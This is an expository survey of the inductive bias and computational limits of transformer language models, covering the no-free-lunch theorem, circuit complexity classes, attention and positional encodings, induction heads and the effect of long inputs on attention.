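# Inductive bias and universal computation in transformer language models: attention, chain of thought and reasoning modes

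## Inductive bias, universal computation and the transformer

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Almost every large one today is a transformer, an architecture introduced in 2017 that now also dominates work on images and speech. The same design can translate, write programs and work through mathematics, so it must be able to represent a wide range of functions from inputs to outputs. The set of functions that an architecture can represent with some setting of its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) is its *expressive power*.

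A network that can represent almost any function can also represent countless wrong ones that agree with every training example. A learning method's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this bias as a prior over the space of functions, a weighting of the candidates that exists before any data arrive. Bayesian statisticians write such a prior down, whereas in a neural network it results from the architecture, the random starting weights, the training objective and the procedure that adjusts the weights.

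### Why examples never fix the rule

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a number puzzle in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. An unknown function $f$ takes and returns whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner sees that $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$. What is $f(0)$?

Most people would answer 0, on the rule $f(x)=x$. But consider

$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19},$$

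where "mod 19" means that counting starts again from 0 after 18. The product vanishes at 4, 8 and 11, so this rule fits the three observations just as well. At 0 the product is $-352$, which is 9 modulo 19, and so $f(0)=9$. Other rules give every other value. Sixteen inputs remain unseen, each with 19 possible outputs, which leaves $19^{16}$ functions (about 288 quintillion) that agree with the data. Exactly $19^{15}$ of them assign any given value to $f(0)$. The observations have eliminated an enormous number of functions without favouring any answer at 0.

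The size of a family of functions is not enough to justify preferring $f(x)=x$ to the odd rule above. There are only 361 straight lines $a_1x+a_0$ modulo 19, against 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, and statistical learning theory shows that a learner confined to a small family will probably do about as well on fresh data as on its training data. But Ebtekar and colleagues point to the family $x^3-4x^2+a_1x+a_0$, which also has 361 members and contains the odd rule. Choosing this family looks like cheating because its leading terms come from that rule, but its size does not reflect that. A small family protects against overfitting, which is doing well on the training data and badly elsewhere, but not against underfitting, where no member of the family comes close to the truth. Low polynomial degree is not a general guide either, because the function that rounds $x$ down to a multiple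 of ten is easy to describe, yet low-degree polynomials fit it very badly.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer turned this kind of counting into a theorem in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with the task of predicting, on each of three mornings, whether the oatmeal will be tasty, given the mornings before. There are $2^3=8$ possible histories and $2^7=128$ possible prediction methods, since a method must fix a guess for each of seven possible records of past breakfasts. Every method has the same tally over the eight histories: no mistakes in one, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. This holds both for the method that expects the past to continue and for the method that always expects the reverse.

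The *no-free-lunch theorem* extends this count to learning in general. Averaged over all possible target functions, each equally likely, every learning method has the same accuracy on inputs outside its training set. That accuracy is 50% with two possible labels, as *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) restates the result, and $1/k$ with $k$ possible outputs. In the number puzzle, one in nineteen of the remaining functions agrees with the learner's guess for $f(0)$, whatever that guess is.

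The no-free-lunch result depends on treating every function as equally likely. The label of one input then carries no information about the label of another, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this comes close to assuming that learning is impossible. Wolpert had concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent. If so, cross-validation, which picks the method that does best on held-out examples, would be no better justified than picking the method that does worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude more narrowly that no method that takes in only data can succeed everywhere, so each such method must have an inductive bias. They add that many standard algorithms explicitly require the user to supply this bias as a model, and that theory can justify the algorithm relative to that model.

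Wolpert's later account, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), fits this reading fairly well. It expresses performance as an inner product of two vectors indexed by all target functions, so a learner does well to the extent that its preferences align with the functions that actually occur. Real data are far from random, so one method can still beat another in practice.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that a learner cannot acquire the right bias from experience alone. A list of past problems is itself a set of observations, so the same counting applies to it. They imagine creatures that each carry a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same set of numbers. On successive days the environment tests them on the inputs 4, 8 and 11, and a creature survives only if its output equals the input. If the first generation contains all functions in equal shares, one in nineteen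 of the survivors passes the test on a new input on the fourth day, which is what chance would give. Selection can strengthen a preference that the starting population had, but it cannot create one. They recommend a bias towards functions that a short program can compute from information already at hand, and they discuss preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate a learner with this bias.

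### Representing a solution, finding it, and keeping it on new cases

The claim that a transformer "can do" a task may mean several things. It may mean that some setting of the weights performs the task, which is a question about expressive power that a proof can sometimes settle. It may mean that training finds such a setting. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on examples, and it may not reach a good setting even if one exists. Or the claim may mean that the trained model stays correct on cases unlike those it has seen. For sequences, the most important case is *length generalisation*, which means staying correct on inputs or reasoning traces longer than any in training.

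Teney and colleagues trained small transformers on elementary tasks such as addition and looking up an item in a list, with several random starting points for each task. On some tasks, accuracy and learning speed varied hugely between starting points. A successful run shows that good weights exist, so when another run of the same network does badly, training has failed to find them. On some other tasks, including nested arithmetic modulo 7, the standard network fitted its training data perfectly but still made errors on new examples of the same kind. Teney and colleagues could remove those errors by replacing some of the network's fixed activation functions with ones tuned to the task. The tuned networks were often worse than the standard one at other tasks, roughly as the no-free-lunch theorem predicts.

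### Turing machines and Turing-completeness

The standard yardstick for expressive power is the *Turing machine*, which Alan Turing described in the 1930s. It has an unlimited tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, a finite set of internal states and a finite table of rules. At each step the machine reads the symbol under the head. Depending on that symbol and the machine's current state, it writes a symbol, moves the head one cell left or right, and either enters a new state or halts.

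A Turing machine that checks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s needs two working states, "even so far" and "odd so far". It moves right along the string, switches state at every 1, and at the first blank cell writes its answer and halts. More complex rule tables can carry out more complex computations, and according to the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, there is a Turing machine for every algorithm.

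A class of systems is *Turing-complete* if, for every function that some Turing machine computes, the class contains a system that computes it on inputs of any length. Each member of the class may still be very limited. A machine that only tells even from odd cannot add two numbers, but the class of all Turing machines is complete because other machines in it compute the functions this one cannot. Similarly, transformers would be Turing-complete as a class if, for every program, some setting of the weights ran it. That would not establish what any particular trained model computes.

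A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of that machine and its input. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is likewise a single finite-size transformer that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt.

Computing a function with a separate device for each input length is a weaker result than computing it with one device for all lengths, as Boolean circuits show. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates with a fixed number of input wires, so a circuit for 100-bit inputs cannot process 101 bits. Theorists therefore speak of a family of circuits, one for each length. John Savage showed in 1972 that if a Turing machine decides a yes-or-no problem in $T(n)$ steps, then for each length $n$ some circuit with on the order of $T(n)^2$ gates gives the same answers. Each of these circuits still handles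 only one input length, so none of them is universal.

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that many proofs of Turing-completeness for transformers let the amount of text the model can read, or the number of digits it calculates with, grow with the input. In their view, such proofs establish useful bounds on resources but not Turing-completeness, which requires one fixed system to handle every length. They include the proof for the all-purpose transformer in *Ask, and it shall be given* in this group. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, make the same distinction. Earlier constructions supply a transformer that reproduces a given Turing machine's output up to a given maximum length, but Qiao, Yu and colleagues prove that a single transformer with fixed numerical precision cannot do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length.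 The distinction matters in practice because deployed models have finite windows and finite precision.

### Four levels of difficulty

A machine can be Turing-complete even if its computations take longer than the age of the universe. To compare transformers with one another, theorists use finer classes of problems, and Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* why some of the most useful classes are defined by circuits. A transformer processes all positions of its input in parallel through a fixed number of layers, much as a circuit of fixed depth does. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from an input to the output, and its size is the number of gates. The four most important classes follow, from smallest to largest.

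AC0 contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits of fixed depth, whatever the input length, can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. Each gate may take any number of inputs, and the circuit's size may grow at most polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of the input length). TC0 is defined the same way but also allows majority gates, which output 1 exactly when more than half of their inputs are 1 and so make counting possible. For both classes, theorists usually require that a simple procedure generate the circuit for each input length, so that the circuits cannot encode answers that no algorithm could compute.

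The other two classes are defined using Turing machines. Logarithmic space contains the problems a machine can solve when it can read its input freely but has a separate work tape whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input length. The tape can hold a few counters or a few pointers to places in the input. A pointer into a million symbols takes 20 bits. Polynomial time contains the problems a machine can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input length, with no separate limit on the tape.

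Each class includes the one before:

$$\mathrm{AC}^0 \subseteq \mathrm{TC}^0 \subseteq \text{logarithmic space} \subseteq \text{polynomial time}.$$

AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, because no AC0 family computes majority. Nobody has proved that either of the later steps is strict, or even that TC0 differs from polynomial time, though most researchers believe that it does. *Unconditional Separation between LL and CLL* (October 2026) still describes Tree Evaluation as a central candidate for separating logarithmic space from polynomial time, although an algorithm now solves it in space of order $\log n \log\log n$. A result that places some kind of transformer inside TC0 therefore rules out some tasks outright and others only if the classes differ.

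### The transformer, step by step

The language models in common use are *decoder-only* transformers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. In the simplest version this embedding is a sum,

$$x_i = \mathrm{WE}(w_i) + \mathrm{PE}(i),$$

where $\mathrm{WE}(w_i)$ is a learned vector for the token at position $i$, and $\mathrm{PE}(i)$ is the positional encoding, a signal that marks where the token stands in the sequence. Many current models bring the position in at the next step instead.

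The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The first is *self-attention*, the only place where information moves between positions. Learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn every vector into three others, a query $q_i = W_Qx_i$, a key $k_i = W_Kx_i$ and a value $v_i = W_Vx_i$. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ gives a score for how relevant position $j$ is to position $i$. The *softmax* function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

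$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\!\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}\right)}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp\!\left(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}\right)}, \qquad y_i = W_O\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{i,j}\,v_j .$$

Here $d_{\text{key}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is another learned matrix. If a position can draw on three tokens whose scores, after division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$, are 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Most of the information then comes from the token with the highest score, but the other two also contribute. The sums run only over $j\le i$ because a decoder masks the future, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. A layer usually runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and adds their results.

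The second part is a *feed-forward* network, which works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{ff}(y) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1y+b_1)+b_2 .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a nonlinearity like this, the feed-forward formula would reduce to a single linear map. The attention and feed-forward parts each add their result to the incoming vector, so a layer refines the vector instead of overwriting it. Real models also rescale the vectors between steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that this layer normalisation can drastically change expressive power, depending on how a proof models it.

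After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run from the input to this prediction is a *forward pass*. A decoding rule then chooses a token, either the most probable one or a random draw, and the software appends it to the sequence and runs the network again on the result. This loop, *autoregressive decoding*, produces all of a language model's output. The weights and the number of layers stay the same throughout. A longer input gives each layer more positions to average over, but does not add successive rounds of computation to a forward pass.

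### Chain of thought and reasoning modes

More rounds become available if the model writes something down before it answers. A *chain of thought* consists of tokens that a model writes before its answer and reads back as input to later steps. Qiao and colleagues use arithmetic as their example. Given $2+2*(5-1)+3$, a model might continue

$$= 2+2*4+3 = 2+8+3 = 10+3 = 13 .$$

Everything before the last equals sign is chain of thought, and 13 is the answer. The network only has to simplify a small part of the previous expression, which is already in its context, to write the next one. The work is spread over one forward pass per token.

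In a *reasoning mode*, a model writes a long chain of thought before answering, as it has been trained to do, often with an adjustable level of effort. Ebtekar and colleagues identify attention and reasoning modes as the developments moving leading models towards general, even universal, forms of computation.

### Four small tasks

Theorists and experimenters often study a few tasks that are simple to state. One is *parity*, the task of the two-state machine described above, which is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. The string 10110 contains three, so the answer is no. Changing any single symbol changes the answer, so a model cannot safely give any part of the input a small weight.

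In the *copying* task, a model must repeat its input. Teney and colleagues trained transformers to copy strings of 2 to 10 tokens drawn from eight symbols, and a standard transformer failed completely on strings of 16 to 20. The short strings are consistent with the rule "repeat the input", but also with any number of rules that fail on longer strings, just as the three observations in the number puzzle were consistent with $f(0)=9$.

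*Composing permutations of five objects* means tracking an arrangement through a series of rearrangements. Starting from A B C D E, swapping the first and second objects and then the second and fifth gives B E C D A, while the same two swaps in the opposite order give E A C D B. There are 120 arrangements, and because the order of the moves matters, counting how often each move occurred is not enough to determine the final one. With two objects, the task reduces to parity, since an even number of swaps restores the original order.

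*Evaluating a Boolean formula* means working out whether an expression built from 0, 1, AND, OR, NOT and brackets equals 1 or 0. In ((1 AND 0) OR (NOT 0)), the left bracket gives 0 and the right bracket gives 1, so the whole formula equals 1. Brackets can be nested to any depth, so working from the inside out can require a number of sequential steps that grows with the length of the formula.

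## What attention makes easy to compute

Because information moves between positions only through self-attention, the assumptions inside that one step account for much of the transformer's inductive bias.

### Lookup by content

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, describes attention as a function of a query and a set of key–value pairs. A dictionary in a programming language is similar, but it returns only the value whose key equals the query. Attention returns a weighted average of the values, with more weight on those whose keys are more similar to the query.

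In the sentence "Maria phoned Piotr because she was late", a head could give "she" a query that has a large dot product with the keys of women's names. It would then add information from "Maria" to the vector at "she". The attention score does not depend on the distance between the two words unless a positional encoding makes it, so the same weights would work if the name were fifty words back.

The formula divides each score by $\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$ to keep this lookup from becoming too sharp. If the components of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_{\text{key}}$. The original model used 64 components, so undivided scores would typically lie about 8 above or below zero, and softmax would often put nearly all the weight on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the gradients used to adjust the model's parameters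 in training then become extremely small. They also ran eight heads in parallel, because a single head returns one average, which blurs the information when a position needs several pieces at once.

### Where order comes from

Without the mask and the positional encoding, the output of attention at position $i$ is a sum over tokens in which the score of token $j$ depends only on the vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$. Swapping two of the other tokens changes the order of the terms but not their sum, so attention at the word "bites" gives the same result for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". The feed-forward part applies the same function at every position, so later layers cannot distinguish the two sentences either. The network therefore treats its input as an unordered collection of tokens, a property called *permutation symmetry*.

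A decoder's mask partly breaks the symmetry. After one layer, the vector at c is a weighted average over the same three tokens in "a b c" and "b a c". But the vector at a depends only on a in "a b c" and on both a and b in "b a c", and the second layer passes this difference on to c. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained decoders with no positional encoding and found them competitive with standard ones across data sets, model sizes and sequence lengths. They conjecture that the mask lets the network estimate how many tokens precede each position.

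The mask gives models a rather lopsided sense of position, though. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) found that models with only the mask could learn that the start of a sequence mattered most, but not that the end did. Models with an explicit position encoding, of which there are several kinds, learned both.

An *absolute* encoding gives each position its own vector and adds it to the token's embedding. Vaswani and colleagues used sine and cosine waves,

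$$\mathrm{PE}(pos,2i)=\sin\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d}}\right),\qquad \mathrm{PE}(pos,2i+1)=\cos\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d}}\right),$$

with wavelengths from about 6 positions to about 63,000. For any fixed offset $k$, the encoding of position $pos+k$ is a linear function of the encoding of $pos$, and they expected this to help the model learn rules such as "three tokens back". Encodings that the model learned from data, one vector per position, gave nearly identical results, but a model has no such vector for positions beyond its training length.

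*Rotary position embedding* (RoPE), which *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes as the most common method today, adds nothing to the embedding. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow through an angle proportional to the token's position. Suppose that a query arrow of length $|q|$ stands at position $m$ and a key arrow of length $|k|$ at position $n$, with an angle $\varphi$ between them before the turn. Their contribution to the score becomes

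$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big(\varphi+(m-n)\theta\big).$$

The attention score depends on the positions only through the offset $m-n$, and rotating a vector does not change its length. Each pair of coordinates rotates at its own speed, $\theta_\ell=b^{-2\ell/d}$ for some base $b$. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token and so distinguishes nearby tokens, while the slow pairs distinguish tokens that are far apart.

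Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, proposed a simpler method, *attention with linear biases* (ALiBi), so that a model could train on short texts and still work on longer ones. It subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance:

$$s_{i,j}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}-m\,(i-j).$$

The designer fixes the slope $m$ for each head before training. With eight heads, the slopes are $1/2$, $1/4$ and so on down to $1/256$. The steepest head subtracts 10 from the attention score of a token 20 places back, which multiplies its weight relative to the current token by about 0.00005. The flattest head subtracts only 0.08, so the token keeps 92% of its relative weight. ALiBi thus builds in a preference for recent tokens, whereas RoPE lets the model learn which offsets matter.

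### Convolution and recurrence compared

Older architectures build in much stronger assumptions about their input. A *convolutional* layer computes each output from a small window of neighbouring inputs and uses the same weights for every window. This builds in the assumptions that nearby inputs matter most and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs. A *recurrent* layer reads the input one token at a time and updates a hidden state of fixed size. This builds in the assumptions that order matters and that all the information needed later fits into that state. Attention instead keeps a separate vector for every earlier token and weights them by content.

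Vaswani and colleagues compared the computational requirements of self-attention, recurrent and convolutional layers for a sequence of length $n$, vectors of $d$ numbers and a convolution window of width $k$. The table entries are orders of growth.

| Layer | Work per layer | Steps that must run in sequence | Longest path between two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | $n^2d$ | constant | constant |
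| Recurrent | $nd^2$ | $n$ | $n$ |
| Convolutional | $knd^2$ | constant | $\log_k n$ |

In a text of 1,000 tokens, information from the first token reaches the last through 999 successive updates in a recurrent network. A stack of convolutions of width 3 needs about seven layers, even when each layer skips over more positions than the one below. Attention needs one layer. Longer paths make dependencies between distant tokens harder to learn. However, the computation in attention grows with the square of the text length $n$, so attention takes fewer operations than recurrence only while $n$ is smaller than the dimension $d$ of the token vectors.

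Models with weaker built-in assumptions also need more training data. The best-known demonstration is the vision transformer, a nearly standard transformer that a Google team led by Alexey Dosovitskiy applied to square patches of images in 2020. After training on about 1.3 million labelled images, it was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size, because it had to learn from examples the regularities that convolution assumes. When it was first trained on 14 to 300 million images, it matched or beat the convolutional networks.

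The gap between the two architectures later proved much smaller given enough data, or enough artificial variation in it. Within months Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook trained a vision transformer to competitive accuracy on the 1.3 million images alone, largely by showing it many distorted, cropped and blended copies of each picture. In 2023 a Google DeepMind team found that convolutional networks trained on billions of images matched vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computing.

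The assumptions of standard attention seem to fit language fairly well. When Teney and colleagues let training reshape the softmax and the activation functions for English text or computer code, performance improved consistently but only slightly. These gains carried over from one kind of text to another, unlike most of the gains on their algorithmic tasks.

### An induction head, step by step

Two successive lookups can compute something that neither can compute alone. For example, a model might read A B C A, where the letters stand for arbitrary tokens, and have to predict the next token. The only useful clue is that B followed A the last time A appeared.

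In the first layer, a *previous-token head* gives nearly all its attention weight to the preceding position, which requires some source of positional information. It adds information about the preceding token to each vector, so the vector at B contains "B, preceded by A", the one at C contains "C, preceded by B", and the one at the last A contains "A, preceded by C".

In a later layer, an *induction head* at the last A forms its query from the current token, A, and its keys from the information that the previous-token head wrote at each position. The query matches the key at B, the only token preceded by A. The head copies B's identity to the last position, which raises the probability of B as the next token. One layer is not enough, because B's key in the first layer depends only on B and its position, not on A.

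Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by two behaviours on a repeated random sequence of tokens. It attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one, and its output makes that token more likely. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, it favours "sat on the mat". The same rule applies to any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so it is an algorithm rather than a stored table of common word pairs. They had earlier found such heads in transformers with two attention layers but not in those with one.

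Olsson and colleagues also argued that induction heads may account for most *in-context learning*, which they define as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They analysed 34 transformers during training. In every model with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared in a short period early in training, at the same time as the induction heads. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to that time too. Switching the heads off in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

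*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this more directly on somewhat larger models. Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance accuracy on synthetic sequences. A model with 3 billion weights stayed above chance but lost most of its accuracy. Switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference. This shows that induction heads are needed for that kind of pattern, but it is weaker evidence about in-context learning in ordinary prose.

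In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a modified transformer on a simplified task and found that the training time needed for an induction head to form grows with the square of the context length.

### Dilution in long inputs

A trained induction head also weakens as its input grows. Suppose that the score of B is 8 higher than the scores of all the other tokens. Softmax turns a lead of 8 into a factor of $e^8\approx 2981$, so among $n$ tokens B receives the weight

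$$\frac{e^8}{e^8+(n-1)}.$$

Among the 4 tokens of A B C A, that weight is 0.999. Among 10,000 tokens it is about 0.23, and the other 77% goes to tokens unrelated to the match. Among a million it is 0.003. Keeping a weight of 0.999 among 10,000 tokens would take a lead of about 16. The lead a lookup needs therefore grows only with the logarithm of the length, but a network with fixed weights has a largest lead it can produce. *Hard attention*, a simplification that theorists use in proofs, avoids the problem because it puts weight only on the highest-scoring positions.

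Qiao and colleagues extend this arithmetic from one head to a whole network. They take a fixed transformer with $L$ layers that calculates with unlimited precision, and two inputs of length $n$ that differ in a single token other than the last. They prove that the two outputs at the last position differ by at most

$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n},$$

where $C$ depends on the transformer but not on $n$. The output here is the list of scores from which the model chooses its next token.

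The proof first shows that the numbers in the network stay within fixed bounds however long the input is. A finite vocabulary has a longest embedding vector. Attention takes weighted averages, which are never longer than the longest vector being averaged, and each of the other operations enlarges a vector by a limited amount. Every attention score therefore lies between $-S$ and $S$ for some $S$ that does not depend on the input. At position $j$, the numerator of the softmax is at most $e^S$ and the denominator is at least $j\,e^{-S}$, so no token receives more than $e^{2S}/j$ of the weight.

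So in the first layer, changing one token can shift the vector at a later position $j$ by at most a constant divided by $j$. This bound covers both the token's own contribution and its effect on the weights of the others. In the second layer, position $j$ averages over all the positions before it, and each position $w$ has already shifted by up to a constant over $w$. The sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1j$ grows like $\ln j$, and dividing it by $j$ gives $(\ln j)/j$. Each further layer adds another factor of $\ln j$ in the same way. Qiao and colleagues also construct a transformer that spreads its attention evenly over all positions and reaches this bound up to a constant factor, so the bound's dependence on $n$ cannot be improved in general.

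The theorem's limits depend on the network's depth. For a two-layer network with $C=1$, changing one token among 10,000 shifts the output by less than a thousandth. With 32 layers, a modest depth for a language model, the bound rises until $n$ reaches about 29 trillion and drops below 1 only at around $10^{68}$ tokens. The theorem therefore places no real limit on deep models at the input lengths used in practice.

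The cap on a single weight can take effect much sooner. If scores stay between $-4$ and $4$, the cap $e^{8}/j$ falls below 1 after 2,981 tokens. If they range from $-8$ to $8$, the cap falls below 1 only after nearly 9 million tokens. So a model that learns larger scores can look up single tokens in much longer texts.

How much the bound limits a model also depends on the task. When several tokens change, the bound grows in proportion to their number, so the theorem does not rule out a model telling a long text with 40% ones from one with 60%. Parity is the worst case, because changing any one symbol reverses the answer. A fixed transformer would then have to give opposite answers based on ever smaller differences in its output as inputs get longer. A decoding rule that always takes the highest-scoring token can in principle act on a tiny difference, but a rule that samples at random will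 often choose wrongly. Qiao and colleagues build on this to prove that a single transformer cannot run every program. The bound assumes unlimited precision. On a machine that rounds to a fixed number of digits, two unequal numbers differ by at least one unit in the last digit, and later layers can amplify that difference.

### A preference for functions of few tokens

The dilution bound concerns one network at ever greater lengths. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021) studied networks that train and run at a single length $T$. In *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, they found that the number of examples a transformer needs to learn a function that depends on just a few of its $T$ inputs grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

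Their measure is the *covering number* $\mathcal N$. Fix $m$ examples and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The covering number is the smallest collection of functions such that every function the network can represent agrees with some member of the collection, to within $\varepsilon$, on all $m$ examples. A small covering number means that the network has few really different functions to choose from, so that fewer examples are enough to guard against overfitting. For one attention head, they prove

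$$\log \mathcal N \;\lesssim\; \frac{K}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log(mT),$$

where $K$ depends on the size of the vectors and weight matrices but not on $T$. With 1,000 examples, doubling the context from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens raises the right-hand side by about 5%.

The logarithm arises because attention weights sum to one. If every score changes by at most $\delta$, the total change in the weights is at most $2\delta$, regardless of the number of tokens. The proof therefore only has to control the largest error over all the tokens, whereas a sum of errors would have introduced a factor of $T$.

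The result requires every token vector and weight matrix to stay below a fixed size. It also requires a positional encoding fixed in advance, because if training can adjust a separate vector for each position, the bound may grow in proportion to $T$. A similar bound holds for deep networks that rescale their vectors between steps, but its constant can grow exponentially with the number of layers unless the weight matrices are small.

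A small class of functions is only useful if it contains the right ones. Edelman and colleagues show that an attention head followed by a feed-forward network can represent any function of $s$ chosen bits among $T$, which they call *sparse variable creation*. The head gives roughly equal weight to the $s$ relevant positions, and the feed-forward network stores the right output for each pattern. If only the number of 1s among the chosen bits matters, as in AND, OR or parity, the weights needed grow polynomially with $s$. For an arbitrary function they grow like $2^s$, because there are $2^s$ patterns to store, and the advantage of a small class disappears unless $s$ is very small. The matrix that produces the queries must also grow with $\log(Ts)$. As with the lead of 8, some weights are large enough for any given length, but no fixed weights are large enough for every length.

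To test the prediction, Edelman and colleagues gave transformers strings of random bits whose label was the AND of three hidden positions. A string of 400 positions has 10,586,800 possible triples, and each label carries at most one bit of information, so identifying the triple takes at least 24 examples. In their sample runs with 400 positions, a transformer overfitted with 100 examples and learned the right rule with 200. As the string length $T$ increased, the number of examples needed grew more slowly than $T$.

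They also replaced AND with the parity of three hidden bits out of 10, 15 or 20. The transformers stayed at chance for a while, then jumped to perfect accuracy. Parity is a harder search problem because, in theory, gradient descent needs on the order of $T^s$ steps to find the hidden positions, even when a few examples contain enough information to identify them.

In these experiments the relevant positions are the same for every input, but often they vary, as when a question refers to a particular paragraph of a long document. Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, studied sequences of length $N$ in which each output depends on $q$ tokens and the input specifies the positions of those tokens. They prove that a one-layer transformer with at least $q$ heads can learn such a task from a number of examples that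 hardly depends on $N$, while one with fewer than $q$ heads cannot learn it from any number of examples.

The number of examples a recurrent network needs grows at least as fast as some fixed power of $N$, whatever the network's size. But recurrent networks do nearly as well as transformers when every output depends on the same $q$ tokens, because a fixed-size state can carry a few shared tokens to the end of the sequence. If each output needed its own tokens, the state would have to carry most of the input. Plain feed-forward networks, which have separate weights for each input position, need a number of examples proportional to $N$ even when the outputs share the same tokens. Experiments with $q=1$ and ordinary gradient training showed the same ordering.

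The theorems describe an idealised learner with unlimited computing time, and they assume that the encoding gives the relevant positions in a form that a query can match directly. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues expect that the earlier layers of a real transformer would learn to produce this form.

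## What a transformer can compute in one forward pass

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues asked how many training examples a transformer needs. But even with the best possible weights, the number of layers largely determines what a transformer can compute in one forward pass. A model with 32 layers performs 32 rounds of attention whether the input is a ten-word question or a whole book, so no result can depend on more than 32 successive exchanges between positions.

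The two-state machine that decides parity takes a million steps on a million symbols. A transformer that gives the same answer in one forward pass must use a far more parallel algorithm. Kolaitis and Sengupta therefore prefer to compare transformers with circuits rather than with the older Chomsky hierarchy, which sorts formal languages by the grammar or automaton they require. That hierarchy suits recurrent networks better than layers that process all symbols at once.

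### From layers to circuits

Most of the known limits are proved by simulating a fixed transformer with circuits, one for each input length $n$, that give the same yes-or-no answers. Kolaitis and Sengupta point to a 2022 proof by Yiding Hao, Dana Angluin and Robert Frank that builds a small circuit for each part of a layer and then joins them.

The most important case assumes *log-precision*, meaning that the bits used for each number grow with the logarithm of the input length $n$. This is roughly how many bits it takes to index the positions. If the vectors have a fixed length, everything stored at one position fits into $c\log_2 n$ bits for some constant $c$.

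Most of a layer's arithmetic can then run on lookup tables. A circuit can compute any function of $m$ bits in fixed depth, with one AND gate for each of the $2^m$ input patterns and an OR gate over the patterns whose output is 1. For $m=c\log_2 n$, this takes $n^c$ AND gates, which is polynomial in $n$. At $n=1024$, a function of 20 bits takes $n^2$, or about a million, AND gates. Multiplying a query by a key, taking an exponential and applying the feed-forward part each involve only one or two positions, so the circuit can use a table for each operation, with a copy for every position or pair of positions.

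The sum over all positions is the exception. It depends on every position, which is too many bits for a table, so the circuit computes it with majority gates. With extra constant inputs, a majority gate can test whether at least $k$ of its inputs are 1. To add whole numbers, the circuit can represent each one as a row of wires with that many 1s. For example, 3, 1 and 2 become 1110, 1000 and 1100, and their sum is the total number of 1s, which is 6. The circuit finds this total in a single step, using one "at least $k$" gate in parallel for each possible $k$. Numbers with $c\log_2 n$ bits are at most $n^c$, so the number of wires stays polynomial too.

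Each layer thus becomes a circuit of fixed depth, and stacking the layers multiplies that depth by a constant. If one layer has depth 15, then 32 layers have depth 480 for any input length. The number of gates grows polynomially with input length, so the family of circuits lies in TC0.

### The effect of attention type and precision

Hard attention can make the circuits simpler. With *unique hard attention*, a head copies the value at the single highest-scoring position and breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the leftmost. Tables compare the scores, and one AND gate then checks whether position $j$ scores at least as high as every other position. The circuit doesn't have to average or count, so AND, OR and NOT gates suffice and the transformer stays inside AC0.

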